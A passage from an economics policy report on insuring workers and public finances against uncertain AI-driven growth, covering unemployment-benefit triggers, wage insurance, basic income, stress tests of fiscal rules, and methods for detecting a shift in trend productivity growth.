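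These faults are fairly cheap to fix. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose dropping the comparison with past years, allowing up to 73 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 10%, and adding $50 to weekly payments whenever the trigger is on. At 2018 benefit levels, this would cost an extra $13 billion a year in a mild recession and $53 billion in a very severe one. The trigger costs nothing in good times, and no state paid Extended Benefits in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The extra cost may be even smaller in practice, because Congress passes emergency laws anyway. In *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) used simulated job histories and found that common proposals for automatic triggers would cost about the same as those laws.

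### False alarms and missed alarms

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed a faster trigger in 2019. It starts automatic payments to households when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level over the previous 12 months. In the recessions since 1970, the payments would have started within a few months.

The Sahm rule wrongly signaled a recession in July 2024. The unemployment rates for May, June and July were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%. Their average, 4.13%, was 0.53 points above the previous low of 3.60%, which exceeded the rule's threshold of 0.5 points. Sahm pointed out at the time that unemployment had risen partly because more people, many of them immigrants, were looking for work. Under the original proposal, the signal would have triggered payments to households of about 0.7% of GDP in the first year,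 or roughly $200 billion in 2024, when the Federal Reserve was still trying to bring inflation down.

A false alarm would cost much less if it only lengthened unemployment benefits, because few people stay out of work for more than 26 weeks in a healthy economy. For the same reason, longer benefits would help little early in a real recession. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber found that triggers designed to start immediately would extend benefits in healthier labour markets than those in which Congress has usually extended them. One answer is to start with a small payment and increase it only if unemployment keeps rising. A first payment of 0.2% of GDP would have limited the cost of the 2024 false alarm to about $60 billion.

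Longer benefits can also weaken the incentive to find work, because people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out. But the overall effect on unemployment seems to depend on how long benefits already last. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) found that extensions had very little effect when benefits were already long, as in the years after 2008, but a substantial effect when they were short. The incentive problem is therefore largest for the first extension beyond 26 weeks, which is the one a false alarm would trigger.

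AI could also eliminate jobs too slowly to activate any of these triggers. In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points over 30 years, while 4% of the adult population leaves the labour force and so isn't counted as unemployed. Unemployment would rise from today's 4.1% to 6.1%, below the 6.5% threshold. It would never rise by close to half a point in a year, so it wouldn't activate Sahm's trigger either.

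A better indicator of slow job losses is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, compared with a fixed level instead of the recent past. If the scenario affected that group about as much as everyone else, the share would fall by about 5 percentage points over 30 years. A threshold 2 percentage points below today's level would start the help after about 12 years. A government could use this trigger for slow losses and an unemployment trigger for sudden ones.

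### Wage insurance

Unemployment insurance stops when someone takes a job, even if it pays far less than the old one. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a worker aged 50 or over who went from a $48,000 job to a $40,000 one could get half the difference, $4,000 a year, for up to two years.

Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified were more likely to have a job over the next few years and earned more, mostly because they went back to work sooner. The programme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue. In a Canadian trial in the 1990s, however, offering workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years had only a small effect on how many found work, and a German programme also did poorly. The American result comes from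 people of about 50 in industries hit by trade, so younger office workers might respond differently.

Wage insurance should work well if AI moves workers from one occupation to another, but it would do little if employers stopped hiring, because workers have to take a new job to receive it. Some will also think it unfair that people who earn the same now would receive different amounts depending on what they used to earn.

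### Retraining

Government retraining has disappointing results on average, but some programmes work. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that train people for occupations in demand locally, and found large and lasting gains in earnings. These programmes screen applicants and mostly serve low-paid workers, so a laid-off accountant may not gain as much.

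Hyman (2022) studied the retraining and other support in Trade Adjustment Assistance by comparing workers whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict investigators. Workers who got this help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their yearly advantage had mostly disappeared by the end of the decade. Hyman suspects that technological change had made some of their new skills less valuable. If technology changes faster, new skills might lose their value sooner, which is a reason to prefer short courses that people can repeat.

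Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reports that economists have proposed a similar programme for automation. It would initially get roughly $700 million a year, as Trade Adjustment Assistance used to. That is only about $233 for each of the 3 million people in the milder job-loss scenario. At $10,000 each, the programme would cost $30 billion a year, about 0.1% of GDP. Proving that AI caused a particular layoff would be difficult, so the Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* supports expanding existing programmes for all workers instead.

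### Public ownership of shares

If income moves from workers to shareholders, a government can make the public shareholders too, through a public fund. Dynan and colleagues see some advantages in this over taxing profits. Congress can cut a tax with a narrow majority, but selling off the fund would probably be harder. Companies also work hard to avoid tax but want to pay their shareholders.

The risk is manageable if the fund is small. Suppose the government borrows 1% of GDP at 3% above inflation and buys shares. If the shares return nothing after inflation for ten years, as they might during stagnation, the government loses about 0.3% of GDP. If they return 7% a year, it gains about 0.6%. But the US stock market is worth about two and a half times GDP, so the fund would own only 0.4% of it, far too little to make up for a large fall in wages.

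A share fund is also much harder to expand later than a training programme. By the time capital's share of income passed a threshold, investors would have seen the change coming and bid up share prices. If prices had doubled, the same money would buy half as much of each company, so a trigger is a poor way to start share purchases. A government that wants this insurance must buy shares early or require companies to hand some over as a tax. If it waits, a tax on consumption would be more useful, because it can tax profits that owners have already made when they spend them.

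Capital's share of income is a poor indicator because economists disagree about how to measure it. Statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay and how much is profit. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013) attributed about a third of the measured fall in the US labour share to how statisticians made this split. Dongya Koh and colleagues (2020) attributed the whole long-run fall to an accounting change that treats software and research as investment. The latest international accounting standards also count data as an asset, which could raise capital's measured share even if nobody's pay changed. A law that used this indicator would at least have to name one published series and fix the method, as the holders of Argentina's growth-linked warrants learned.

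Public shareholdings also give politicians influence over companies. A fund that passively holds the whole market limits this, but Dynan and colleagues note that the safeguards might erode. The US government has already shown some interest in picking companies itself, agreeing in August 2025 to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had promised earlier. Putting shares in individual accounts would reduce political control, but if people could sell them freely, some would do so long before they needed the money.

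### Basic income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It would reach people whom unemployment insurance misses. Only 28% of unemployed Americans received regular unemployment benefits in 2018.

Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every person $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is about 16% of GDP, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Replacing existing benefits with this payment would lower the cost, but would move money from disabled people, pensioners and poor families with children to people who need it less. Studies of smaller payments found modest to moderate reductions in work, which would matter much less if employers had too few jobs to offer.

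Whether a country can afford it depends heavily on growth. The next table gives rough figures for each measure, assuming that 1 million people a year claim wage insurance after a $10,000 pay cut, and that the basic income rises only with prices while the population stays the same.

| Measure | Cost if growth stagnates | Use if growth surges |
|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | $13–53 billion a year in recessions, otherwise nothing | Supports people while they search, if they qualify |
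| Wage insurance | About $10 billion a year before any savings | Speeds the return to work, if jobs exist |
| Small retraining programme | About $0.7 billion a year | Helps people move into growing occupations, if it expands |
| Share fund of 1% of GDP | About 0.3% of GDP if shares return nothing for ten years | Gives the public a small part of higher profits |
| Basic income of $15,000 | 16% of GDP now, 12% after 30 years | Supports people without jobs, for 4% of GDP after 30 years |

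Starting a full basic income now would therefore be poor insurance. If growth stagnated, the government would have to keep paying for it with large tax rises or withdraw money that people had come to rely on. If growth surged, the country could afford it fairly easily, but a payment set near today's poverty line would look small once average incomes had quadrupled.

### Proposals from economists and AI companies

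Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania proposed in 2025 to treat job loss and the shift of income towards capital as separate problems. Adjustment assistance would address the first, and a basic income funded by a tax on the digital economy would address the second. This fits the evidence well, since the government could start the assistance now and leave the basic income until the shift happens.

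Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect labour to eventually earn very little of national income, so they focus on what else to tax. They favour taxing consumption while people still do most of it, and in 2026 they proposed using the revenue to fund a basic income. If AI systems came to use much of the economy's output, taxes on computing hardware might work better. But these taxes would discourage investment, so they are a poor choice if growth is slow.

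Anthropic's framework ties help for workers to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for all Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would add longer unemployment benefits and back rules that slow the replacement of workers, provided the rules apply to every company. It treats basic income and new taxes as ideas to study for unemployment above historical peaks. In the slow scenario described earlier, unemployment would stay near 6%, so the later measures would never start. The framework partly allows for this by having governments also watch wages and the number of people in the labour force.

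OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, proposes a public wealth fund and support that expands automatically when disruption passes set thresholds. It also proposes taxing capital and gains from AI more heavily. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser quoted by Fortune (2026), credited OpenAI for publishing the ideas but said most were not new.

Both companies have a financial interest in the debate. Anthropic's 2025 list includes faster permits for data centres, and OpenAI's includes faster expansion of the electricity grid and wider access to AI. Public help for displaced workers may also reduce opposition to their products, and accounts that hold AI shares would give voters a reason to want AI companies to prosper. But some of the proposals go against the companies' interests. Anthropic concedes that a tax on AI use would directly affect its revenue, and says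 such taxes deserve serious study but does not recommend one. OpenAI calls all its ideas "early and exploratory". Legislators can reasonably use the companies' proposals, but should get cost estimates from someone else.

According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), OpenAI's larger ideas would become politically possible only after severe disruption, which would be too late for any that need years to build. Congress would have to do much less to repair the Extended Benefits program. A Senate bill from July 2025, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act*, would improve its triggers, lengthen benefits when unemployment is high and have the federal government pay the full cost.

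## Testing a set of rules on every growth path

A pension formula, a trigger for unemployment benefits and a limit on borrowing can each look sensible alone but work badly together, or fail on a growth path that nobody checked. A legislature can find many of these faults by testing the rules in simulated futures before it passes them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a procedure for this called robust decision making.

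### How robust decision making works

Economists usually settle on a forecast first and then look for the policy that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend starting with the policy and using the model to look for futures in which it fails. The procedure has five steps:

1. The people who have to decide list their goals, the policies open to them and the things they can't predict, and choose a model that connects these.
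2. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy meets its goals from those in which it doesn't.
4. They compare how the policies do under those conditions and what each one costs.
5. They amend the weak policies, often by adding a trigger, and run everything again.

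Advisers can test a policy without first agreeing on how likely each growth path is. They then only have to judge whether the conditions in which the policy fails are likely enough to matter.

Water planners have used the method most. The US Bureau of Reclamation applied it to the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in seven states. David Groves and colleagues at RAND reported in 2013 that Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, was at risk when the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and also averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. States that disagreed about the future climate could still agree that they needed a plan for those flows.

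An earlier application is closer to economic policy. In 2000 David Robalino and Lempert compared four approaches to greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both, and neither. Under their rules, the tax rose every year but returned to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had either won a large enough market share or clearly failed to.

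Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how fast new technology would become cheaper and how much damage warming would do. They kept 1,611 combinations of input values that reproduced the economic history of 1950–2000. Emissions in the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten across these combinations.

The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two. Robalino and Lempert then compared these two by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy in each future. The tax alone was better when companies adopted new technology easily and warming did little damage. Otherwise the combination was better, and when it was worse, the difference was usually small. They also had a computer search the inputs they had not yet examined for a future that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none.

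The method has hardly been used in fiscal policy. *Strategies for Managing Sovereign Debt* (2014), a doctoral dissertation at RAND's graduate school, demonstrated it by looking for ways of issuing bonds that would hold up under many different assumptions. The dissertation dealt with which bonds a government should sell, not how much it should borrow. No finance ministry appears to have tested its tax and spending rules with the full procedure.

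### Three spending rules over 30 years

A simple version of the test needs only a spreadsheet. Suppose a country starts with debt of 100% of GDP, collects revenue of 18% of GDP every year, and spends 20% on everything except interest. Suppose also, to begin with, that the interest rate equals the growth rate g on every path. The two rates then cancel out in the debt formula, so debt as a share of GDP rises each year by the primary deficit, which is 2 percentage points.

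Rule A fixes spending in advance. Legislators expect baseline growth, so they let spending rise by 1.8% a year after inflation, whatever the economy does. In year t, spending as a percentage of GDP is

spending = 20 × (1.018/(1 + g))ᵗ

Rule B holds spending at 20% of GDP, so it rises faster in a boom and more slowly in stagnation. Rule C does the same but adds a correction. Each year the government must raise taxes or cut spending by 5% of the previous year's debt above 100% of GDP:

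primary deficit = 2 − 0.05 × (debt last year − 100)

If debt was 120% of GDP last year, for example, the correction is 1% of GDP. The table shows the results after 30 years.

| Growth path | Debt, Rule A | Spending, Rule A | Debt, Rule B | Debt, Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 240% | 25% | 160% | 131% |
| Baseline | 160% | 20% | 160% | 131% |
| Boom | 77% | 15% | 160% | 131% |
| Surge | −55% | 8% | 160% | 131% |

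Under Rule A, every department knows how much it can spend in 2050, but the debt depends entirely on growth. In the surge, the government pays off all its debt and owns assets worth 55% of GDP. This is hard to believe, because spending falls to 8% of GDP. That spending would still buy 70% more than it does today, but the United States already spends about 12% of GDP on pensions and the main health programmes. Few legislatures would stick to such a plan while the treasury was accumulating assets.

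Rule B takes growth out of the debt calculation. It also means the country cannot grow out of its debt, because it adds 2% of GDP to that debt every year on every path. Growth of about 2.5% a year would bring debt back to 100% of GDP after 30 years under Rule A, but no growth rate would do so under Rule B, as long as interest rates rise as much as growth does.

American politicians and economists disagree about this same number. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks 3% growth would solve the debt problem, while CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, estimated that just keeping the debt ratio steady would take 5–6%. Swagel was doing rough arithmetic on a conference stage, assuming interest rates of 4–5% and nominal growth of 7–8%. With growth three points above the interest rate, debt of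 100% of GDP shrinks by about 3% of GDP a year, which roughly offsets a primary deficit of that size. If interest rates rose along with growth, even 6% wouldn't be enough.

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) puts the required growth at 3.3% a year over the next decade. Although that sounds close to Bessent's figure, the Committee calculates that it would take TFP growth of around 2.5% a year, compared with 1.9% in the best ten years since the Second World War.

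Rule C also gives the same debt on every path, and a lower one. The debt above 100% of GDP follows

excess debt this year = 0.95 × excess debt last year + 2

so it levels off at 40% of GDP, where the 5% correction exactly offsets the 2% deficit. After 30 years it is most of the way there. What legislators give up is certainty about taxes and spending. By year 30 the correction comes to about 1.5% of GDP, and somebody has to pay it.

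### When interest rates exceed growth

Rules B and C protect the debt ratio from changes in growth only because the interest rate moves with growth. If interest is one point higher than growth, existing debt grows by about 1% a year relative to GDP before the government borrows anything new. Rule B then leaves debt near 204% of GDP after 30 years, and Rule C near 153%. For Rule C the formula becomes

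excess debt this year = 0.96 × excess debt last year + 3

The extra 1 is interest on the original 100% of GDP, and the excess shrinks more slowly because it also bears interest. Debt now heads for 175% of GDP. By year 30 the correction reaches 2.6% of GDP, which gives the government a small primary surplus, but debt is still rising. If the gap were five points, the correction would only match the interest on the excess, and debt would never level off.

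The rule itself can help create such a gap. Swagel estimates that each extra percentage point on the debt ratio raises long-term interest rates by 0.015 percentage points. If that increase applied to all the debt at once, Rule B would end at 184% of GDP instead of 160%, and Rule C at 140% instead of 131%. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, gets a similar effect from a different model. In its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), debt of 300% of GDP raises the interest rate by 2.2 percentage points compared with debt of 95%, or about 0.011 points for each point of debt.

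### Finding where the rules fail

For the third step of robust decision making, legislators have to say what counts as failure. Suppose they will accept debt of up to 150% of GDP after 30 years, and won't let spending fall below 15% of GDP. Both limits are arbitrary, but the method works the same way with any others.

| Rule | Conditions for staying within both limits |
|---|---|
| A | Growth between 1.9% and 2.8% a year, if interest equals growth |
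| B | Interest at least 0.3 points below growth |
| C | Interest less than 0.9 points above growth |
| C with a 10% correction | Interest less than about 2.2 points above growth |

Rule A works only if growth falls within a range less than one percentage point wide. It fails even on the boom path, though narrowly, with spending ending at 14.9% of GDP. Rule B fails unless interest rates are favourable. Doubling the correction in Rule C makes the rule much safer, but near the limit the correction would take almost 5% of GDP a year. If all of that came from spending cuts, spending would fall to about 15% of GDP.

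The tests so far assume that the economy grows smoothly. The Office for Budget Responsibility also tests the effect of a major shock about every nine years that adds 10% of GDP to the debt each time, roughly in line with past experience. If the interest rate equals the growth rate, three such shocks in 30 years raise the final debt to 190% of GDP under Rule B and to 149% under Rule C, just inside the limit.

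But Rule C would require its correction while the economy is still weak. After a shock that adds 10% of GDP to the debt, the government would have to cut spending or raise taxes by an extra 0.5% of GDP the next year. If the country had also adopted automatic payments to households on the scale Claudia Sahm proposed, about 0.7% of GDP in the first year, the correction would offset most of those payments. This conflict is a good reason to test the rules together, since neither looks faulty alone.

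One repair is to suspend the correction for two years after each shock, but debt under Rule C then ends at about 157%, over the limit. Raising the correction to 10% as well brings debt down to 140%, but if the interest rate is also one percentage point above the growth rate, debt ends near 157% again. The legislature can go on to try a larger correction, a shorter pause or a lower starting deficit, until it finds a rule that passes or decides that its limits were unrealistic.

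Orszag, Rubin and Stiglitz would reject Rule C's fixed reference point. In *Fiscal resiliency in a deeply uncertain world*, they argue that simple anchors such as a debt ratio are a poor guide when so much is unknown. They would strengthen the programmes that automatically support the economy in a slump, tie an infrastructure programme to economic conditions, and leave more to judgement. Their objection is reasonable for the 100% figure, since nobody knows what level of debt is dangerous. But their stabilisers deal with recessions and wouldn't by themselves close a primary deficit that persists for 30 years.

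### Official stress tests

Among official tests, Britain's is the closest to the comparison of Rules A and B. The Office for Budget Responsibility projects the public finances for 50 years under unchanged policy, then varies the assumptions. It also calculates how much the government would have to permanently tighten fiscal policy from 2031–32 for debt to be 95% of GDP in 2075–76.

| Scenario | Debt in 2075–76 | Tightening needed |
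|---|---|---|
| Baseline (productivity grows 1.4% a year) | 300% of GDP | 3.8% of GDP |
| Productivity grows 0.4 points faster | 180% | 1.8% |
| Productivity grows 1.2 points more slowly | Roughly 600% | 8.6% |
| Larger starting deficit and regular shocks | 540% | 8.2% |
| Health costs rise only with age and income | 190% | 1.8% |

In the faster-growth scenario, public pay, pensions and welfare benefits keep up with earnings, but other spending stays the same in real terms, so total spending shrinks relative to GDP, as it does under Rule A. When the forecasters held total spending at the same share of GDP as in the baseline, as Rule B would, nearly all of the 120-point improvement disappeared. The rest came from assuming that interest rates don't rise with growth. The forecasters regard the 120-point gain as an upper limit, because British governments have mostly kept spending between 35%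 and 45% of GDP since the war, even when growth was fast.

The table also suggests that controlling health costs would do about as much to limit British debt as raising productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points for half a century. A government has some influence over health costs, and less over productivity growth.

In these projections, the necessary tightening rises from 3.8% of GDP to about 8% if the government waits until the early 2050s. Delay also increases the tightening needed in the simple test. A country following Rule B could keep debt at 100% of GDP by closing its deficit of 2% of GDP at once, but if it waited 15 years, it would have to tighten by 4% of GDP to return debt to that level by year 30.

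The US tests cover a narrower range, half a percentage point of TFP growth either way. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy* (2025) has eight scenarios, six of which vary the economy and two the budget. In the 2024 edition, debt kept rising relative to GDP in all but one scenario, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report*. CBO also runs 1,000 simulations of the economy under current law and publishes a workbook in which anyone can change productivity growth, the labour force, interest rates and inflation.

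The International Monetary Fund (IMF) mostly tests for problems that could arise in the next few years. Its standard growth test for low-income countries lowers growth for two years by one standard deviation of the country's past growth. This is a sensible way to check whether a government could survive a recession, but it is little use for judging the effects of a generation of stagnation and no use for judging those of a surge in growth.

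The IMF's definition of sustainable debt is more useful for judging a rule. As the Office for Budget Responsibility quotes it, the primary balance needed to stabilise debt has to be "economically and politically feasible", both in the baseline and after realistic shocks. When the interest rate was one percentage point above the growth rate, Rule C required a primary surplus of 0.6% of GDP by year 30 and a larger one later. Britain plans a surplus of 1.5% for 2030–31, which would be its largest since 2000–01, and recent British governments have repeatedly postponed such plans. A rule that depends on surpluses for decades may therefore be politically infeasible even if it works in a simulation.

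### Futures that the tests leave out

Testing a rule reveals only the failures that occur on the growth paths tested. The first table assumes that growth never changes, which hides a serious weakness in Rule A. If the economy stagnates for 15 years and then booms for 15, debt under Rule A ends at 192% of GDP. If the boom comes first, debt ends at 114%, although GDP after 30 years is the same. Spending under Rule A outgrows the economy during the stagnation, and if the stagnation comes early, the government carries the extra debt for the rest of the period. Rules B and C give the same results in either order, provided that interest still matches growth.

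The simple test also ignores that the choice of rule can affect growth. Heavy public borrowing, for example, can reduce private investment. According to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections That Will Profoundly Impact* (2026), CBO estimates that stabilising the debt would make the economy 1.4% larger after 30 years than in its baseline. Ma (2026), in *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge*, adds that this would require a primary deficit two percentage points of GDP smaller by 2056. The effect on growth is small, but it favours Rule C over Rule B. The Budget Lab offers a free online model in which interest rates respond to both growth and debt, though it covers only ten years.

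The largest omission is the surge path, which is 3.2 points above the baseline. In the fastest British scenario, productivity grows only 0.4 points a year faster than in the baseline, and CBO adds only half a point to TFP growth. Running more simulations doesn't help if they all draw on the same past. Even Robalino and Lempert, who set out to find surprising futures, didn't let any technology spread faster than the fastest one on record. That was reasonable for power stations in 2000, but the same restriction in a model of AI could exclude the case a government is worried about.

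Analysts who add the surge also have to consider what else would change with it, such as revenue, which the simple test holds at 18% of GDP on every path. If income moved from workers to owners of capital, whom the United States taxes more lightly, revenue might fall gradually to 15%, a loss close to the one implied by the most extreme scenario of Dynan and colleagues. Rule B would then leave debt at about 207% of GDP in a surge, and Rule C at about 162%. By the end, Rule C would require corrections of 3% of GDP a year, even though the country would be more than four times as rich as it is today. Taxing capital income at rates closer to those on pay would prevent much of this, so a legislature preparing for a surge should test its tax code along with its spending rules.

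## Finding out which growth path the economy is on

Even rules that adjust automatically contain numbers that somebody has to update, such as the growth rate that Sweden builds into new pensions. A tax code written for the baseline path may also need rewriting if growth surges. Governments therefore have to judge whether trend growth has changed, which can take a decade or more using ordinary productivity figures.

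### Why a change in trend shows late

Productivity growth swings from year to year for reasons that have little to do with technology. Companies often keep underused staff through a recession, for example, and get more out of them in the recovery. Suppose these swings have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so that growth is within 1.5 points of its trend in about two years out of three. Averaging over n years shrinks the noise to 1.5/√n. By the usual 95% standard, a difference of d points counts as a change in trend only if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20. That requires

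1.96 × 1.5/√n = d, or n = (2.94/d)²

For a change of 1 point, n is 8.6, or about nine years. This is optimistic because it treats the old trend as known exactly. It also gives only an even chance of detecting the change, because if the trend has risen by 1 point, the nine-year average is as likely to show a smaller rise as a larger one. The table applies the formula to moves away from the baseline path, assuming that productivity accounts for the whole change in growth.

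| New path | Change in growth | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | −0.8 points | 14 | 28 |
| Boom | +1.0 points | 9 | 18 |
| Surge | +3.2 points | 1 | 2 |

A sudden surge in growth would be obvious almost at once, but a gradual one would take longer to recognise. Confirming stagnation could take most of a working life, which is a problem because stagnation does the most damage to pensions and public debt.

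A government can act on weaker evidence than the 95% test requires. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the economy has moved from the baseline to the boom path, and growth then averages exactly the boom rate. The official should raise that chance to 38% after four years and 65% after nine. The odds therefore shift well before the data pass the 95% test, and passing it doesn't make the boom 95% certain.

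US output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since 2019, compared with 1.5% in 2007–19. This seven-year record is weak evidence of a faster trend, because swings of the assumed size would quite often produce a gap of 0.6 points by chance.

### How long forecasters took

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts that economists published during the last two large changes in trend productivity growth. In early 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers expected productivity in the whole economy to grow by 2.8% a year. It lowered this forecast to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Economists took about five years to recognize how large the slowdown was.

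They were no quicker to see the improvement of the 1990s. The table shows forecasts of long-run productivity growth at the start of each year, in percent.

| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

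Economists now date the acceleration to the middle of the decade, yet two of the three forecasts were lower in 1997 than in 1995. By the time all three had risen above 2%, about half of the boom was over. Part of the delay came from the data, because statisticians revised the late-1990s figures heavily. (Greenspan, who judged by profits and prices instead, was ahead of most forecasters.)

Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduced these forecasts closely:

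new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If growth comes in 2 points above the estimate, the forecaster raises the estimate by 0.23 points. After a lasting change in trend, the estimate takes almost six years to close half the gap. Doubling the weight on new data to about 0.22 cuts that to less than three years, but noise alone then gives the estimate a typical error of about 0.5 points, up from 0.4. The best weight is very uncertain. One estimate of it has a 90% range that includes zero, and a weight of zero would mean never updating.

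### Models that detect a change sooner

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then at the New York Fed, reduced the delay in identifying a change in trend by adding data on hourly pay and household spending to productivity data, which they had found were not enough on their own. Over long periods, pay and spending tend to grow with productivity, since pay depends on what workers produce and people spend more freely when they expect a rise in income to last. A change that appears in all three series is less likely to be noise.

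Kahn and Rich described a "regime-switching" model in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006). It assumes that the economy occasionally switches between two states, one with trend growth of 1.3% and the other with 2.9%. The model uses data on output, real pay and real consumption, each per hour worked, and uses total hours to filter out the business cycle. Each quarter it estimates the probability that the economy is in the high-growth state.

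Kahn and Rich tested the model by giving it only the figures available each August. The probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the estimate made with hindsight. The model therefore detected the change one to two years after 1997, its own date for the change, and somewhat earlier than the official forecasters did. But Kahn and Rich built the model after the boom had begun, so they already knew what it ought to find. They also gave a different figure for the delay in a conference draft, where they put it at a single quarter.

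The next change in growth was a fairer test of the model. In mid-2005 its estimates began to point to a return to slow growth, mainly because real pay was sluggish. Statisticians then revised pay upwards, the signal disappeared, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called it a "false alarm" and put the chance of low growth below 5%. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which Rich co-wrote, now dates the slowdown to early 2005, so the original signal was right. By August 2007 the model's estimates pointed to slow growth again, so the two-year delay roughly held, but anyone who relied on them in late 2006 would have been confident, wrongly, that growth was still high.

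It has also signalled changes in growth that did not happen, mostly around recessions, and the pandemic's unusual employment figures briefly looked like a boom. In late 2024 the estimated probability of high growth jumped to 41%, largely because statisticians had revised several years of data. Adding share prices, which ought to respond quickly to good news about the future, only made the estimates more erratic.

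AI could cause two further problems. If income moves from workers to owners of capital, pay will lag behind productivity, and the model may classify a boom as slow growth. The model also has only two states, so it can't distinguish a boom from a surge.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) ran a similar model on data to the end of 2025 and put the probability of high growth at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. The difference fits an investment boom, which raises labour productivity more than TFP. With data only up to 1997, just before the gains became clear, it found a similar split and took this as a reason for cautious optimism. This is a fairly weak reason, because the Cleveland Fed's model also gave ambiguous readings in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, and no boom promptly followed the first of these.

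### The productivity J-curve

Official figures may also miss some of the output that a new technology produces. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) studies technologies that spread through the whole economy, such as electricity and computers. To benefit from them, companies have to retrain staff and redesign their work. Statisticians count the hours this takes, but mostly don't count the resulting skills and routines as output.

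Suppose the bakery that makes 2,000 loaves a week in 100 working hours buys an automated oven. For a year, the staff spend five of those hours each week learning to use it and bake only 1,900 loaves a week. Measured productivity falls from 20 loaves an hour to 19, although the staff are also producing know-how. The next year they bake 2,200 loaves a week, and measured productivity jumps by 16%. That overstates the improvement, because part of the gain is a return on the earlier training. A graph of measured productivity over time dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

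Syverson (2022), in a talk also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, gave a formula for the error:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of unrecorded investment − growth of capital)

Here η is unrecorded investment as a share of all output, including the unrecorded part. When η is 3% and measured TFP grows by 1%, unrecorded investment by 20% and capital by 4%, true TFP growth is about 1.45%. If unrecorded investment later stops growing while capital grows by 6%, true TFP growth is only about 0.8%. The error in the growth rate disappears when unrecorded investment and capital grow at similar rates. Research spending has been steady for decades, so it causes little error, while software causes much more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2017 the true level of US TFP was 15.9% above the official one.

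These estimates rely on share prices to infer the unrecorded assets, which assumes that investors value companies correctly. Other evidence supports the effect but not always its estimated size. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, used data on individual firms and found that TFP was understated by about 3% over seven years, most of all in small and young firms. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, compared the United States with other rich countries. According to a VoxEU column on this research, the understatement in the 2010s was large in the United States and fairly small in the other countries studied.

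The J-curve doesn't explain the slowdown after 2004. To explain it, the understatement would have had to increase around then, but Syverson found that correcting for the understatement makes the slowdown larger.

A finance ministry should be wary of the argument for another reason: its supporters can read fast growth as proof of the AI boom and slow growth as the bottom of the J, a sign that the boom is coming. A ministry that wants to use the idea should look for direct evidence of the hidden investment, such as spending on training and reorganisation. Hidden output also gives the ministry no money to spend. The bakery's know-how may be valuable, but it brings in no extra tax until customers buy the bread.

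### The figures in late 2026

US output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The quarterly rate was 3.6%, but the figure for manufacturing was only 0.3%, Newsroom America reported.

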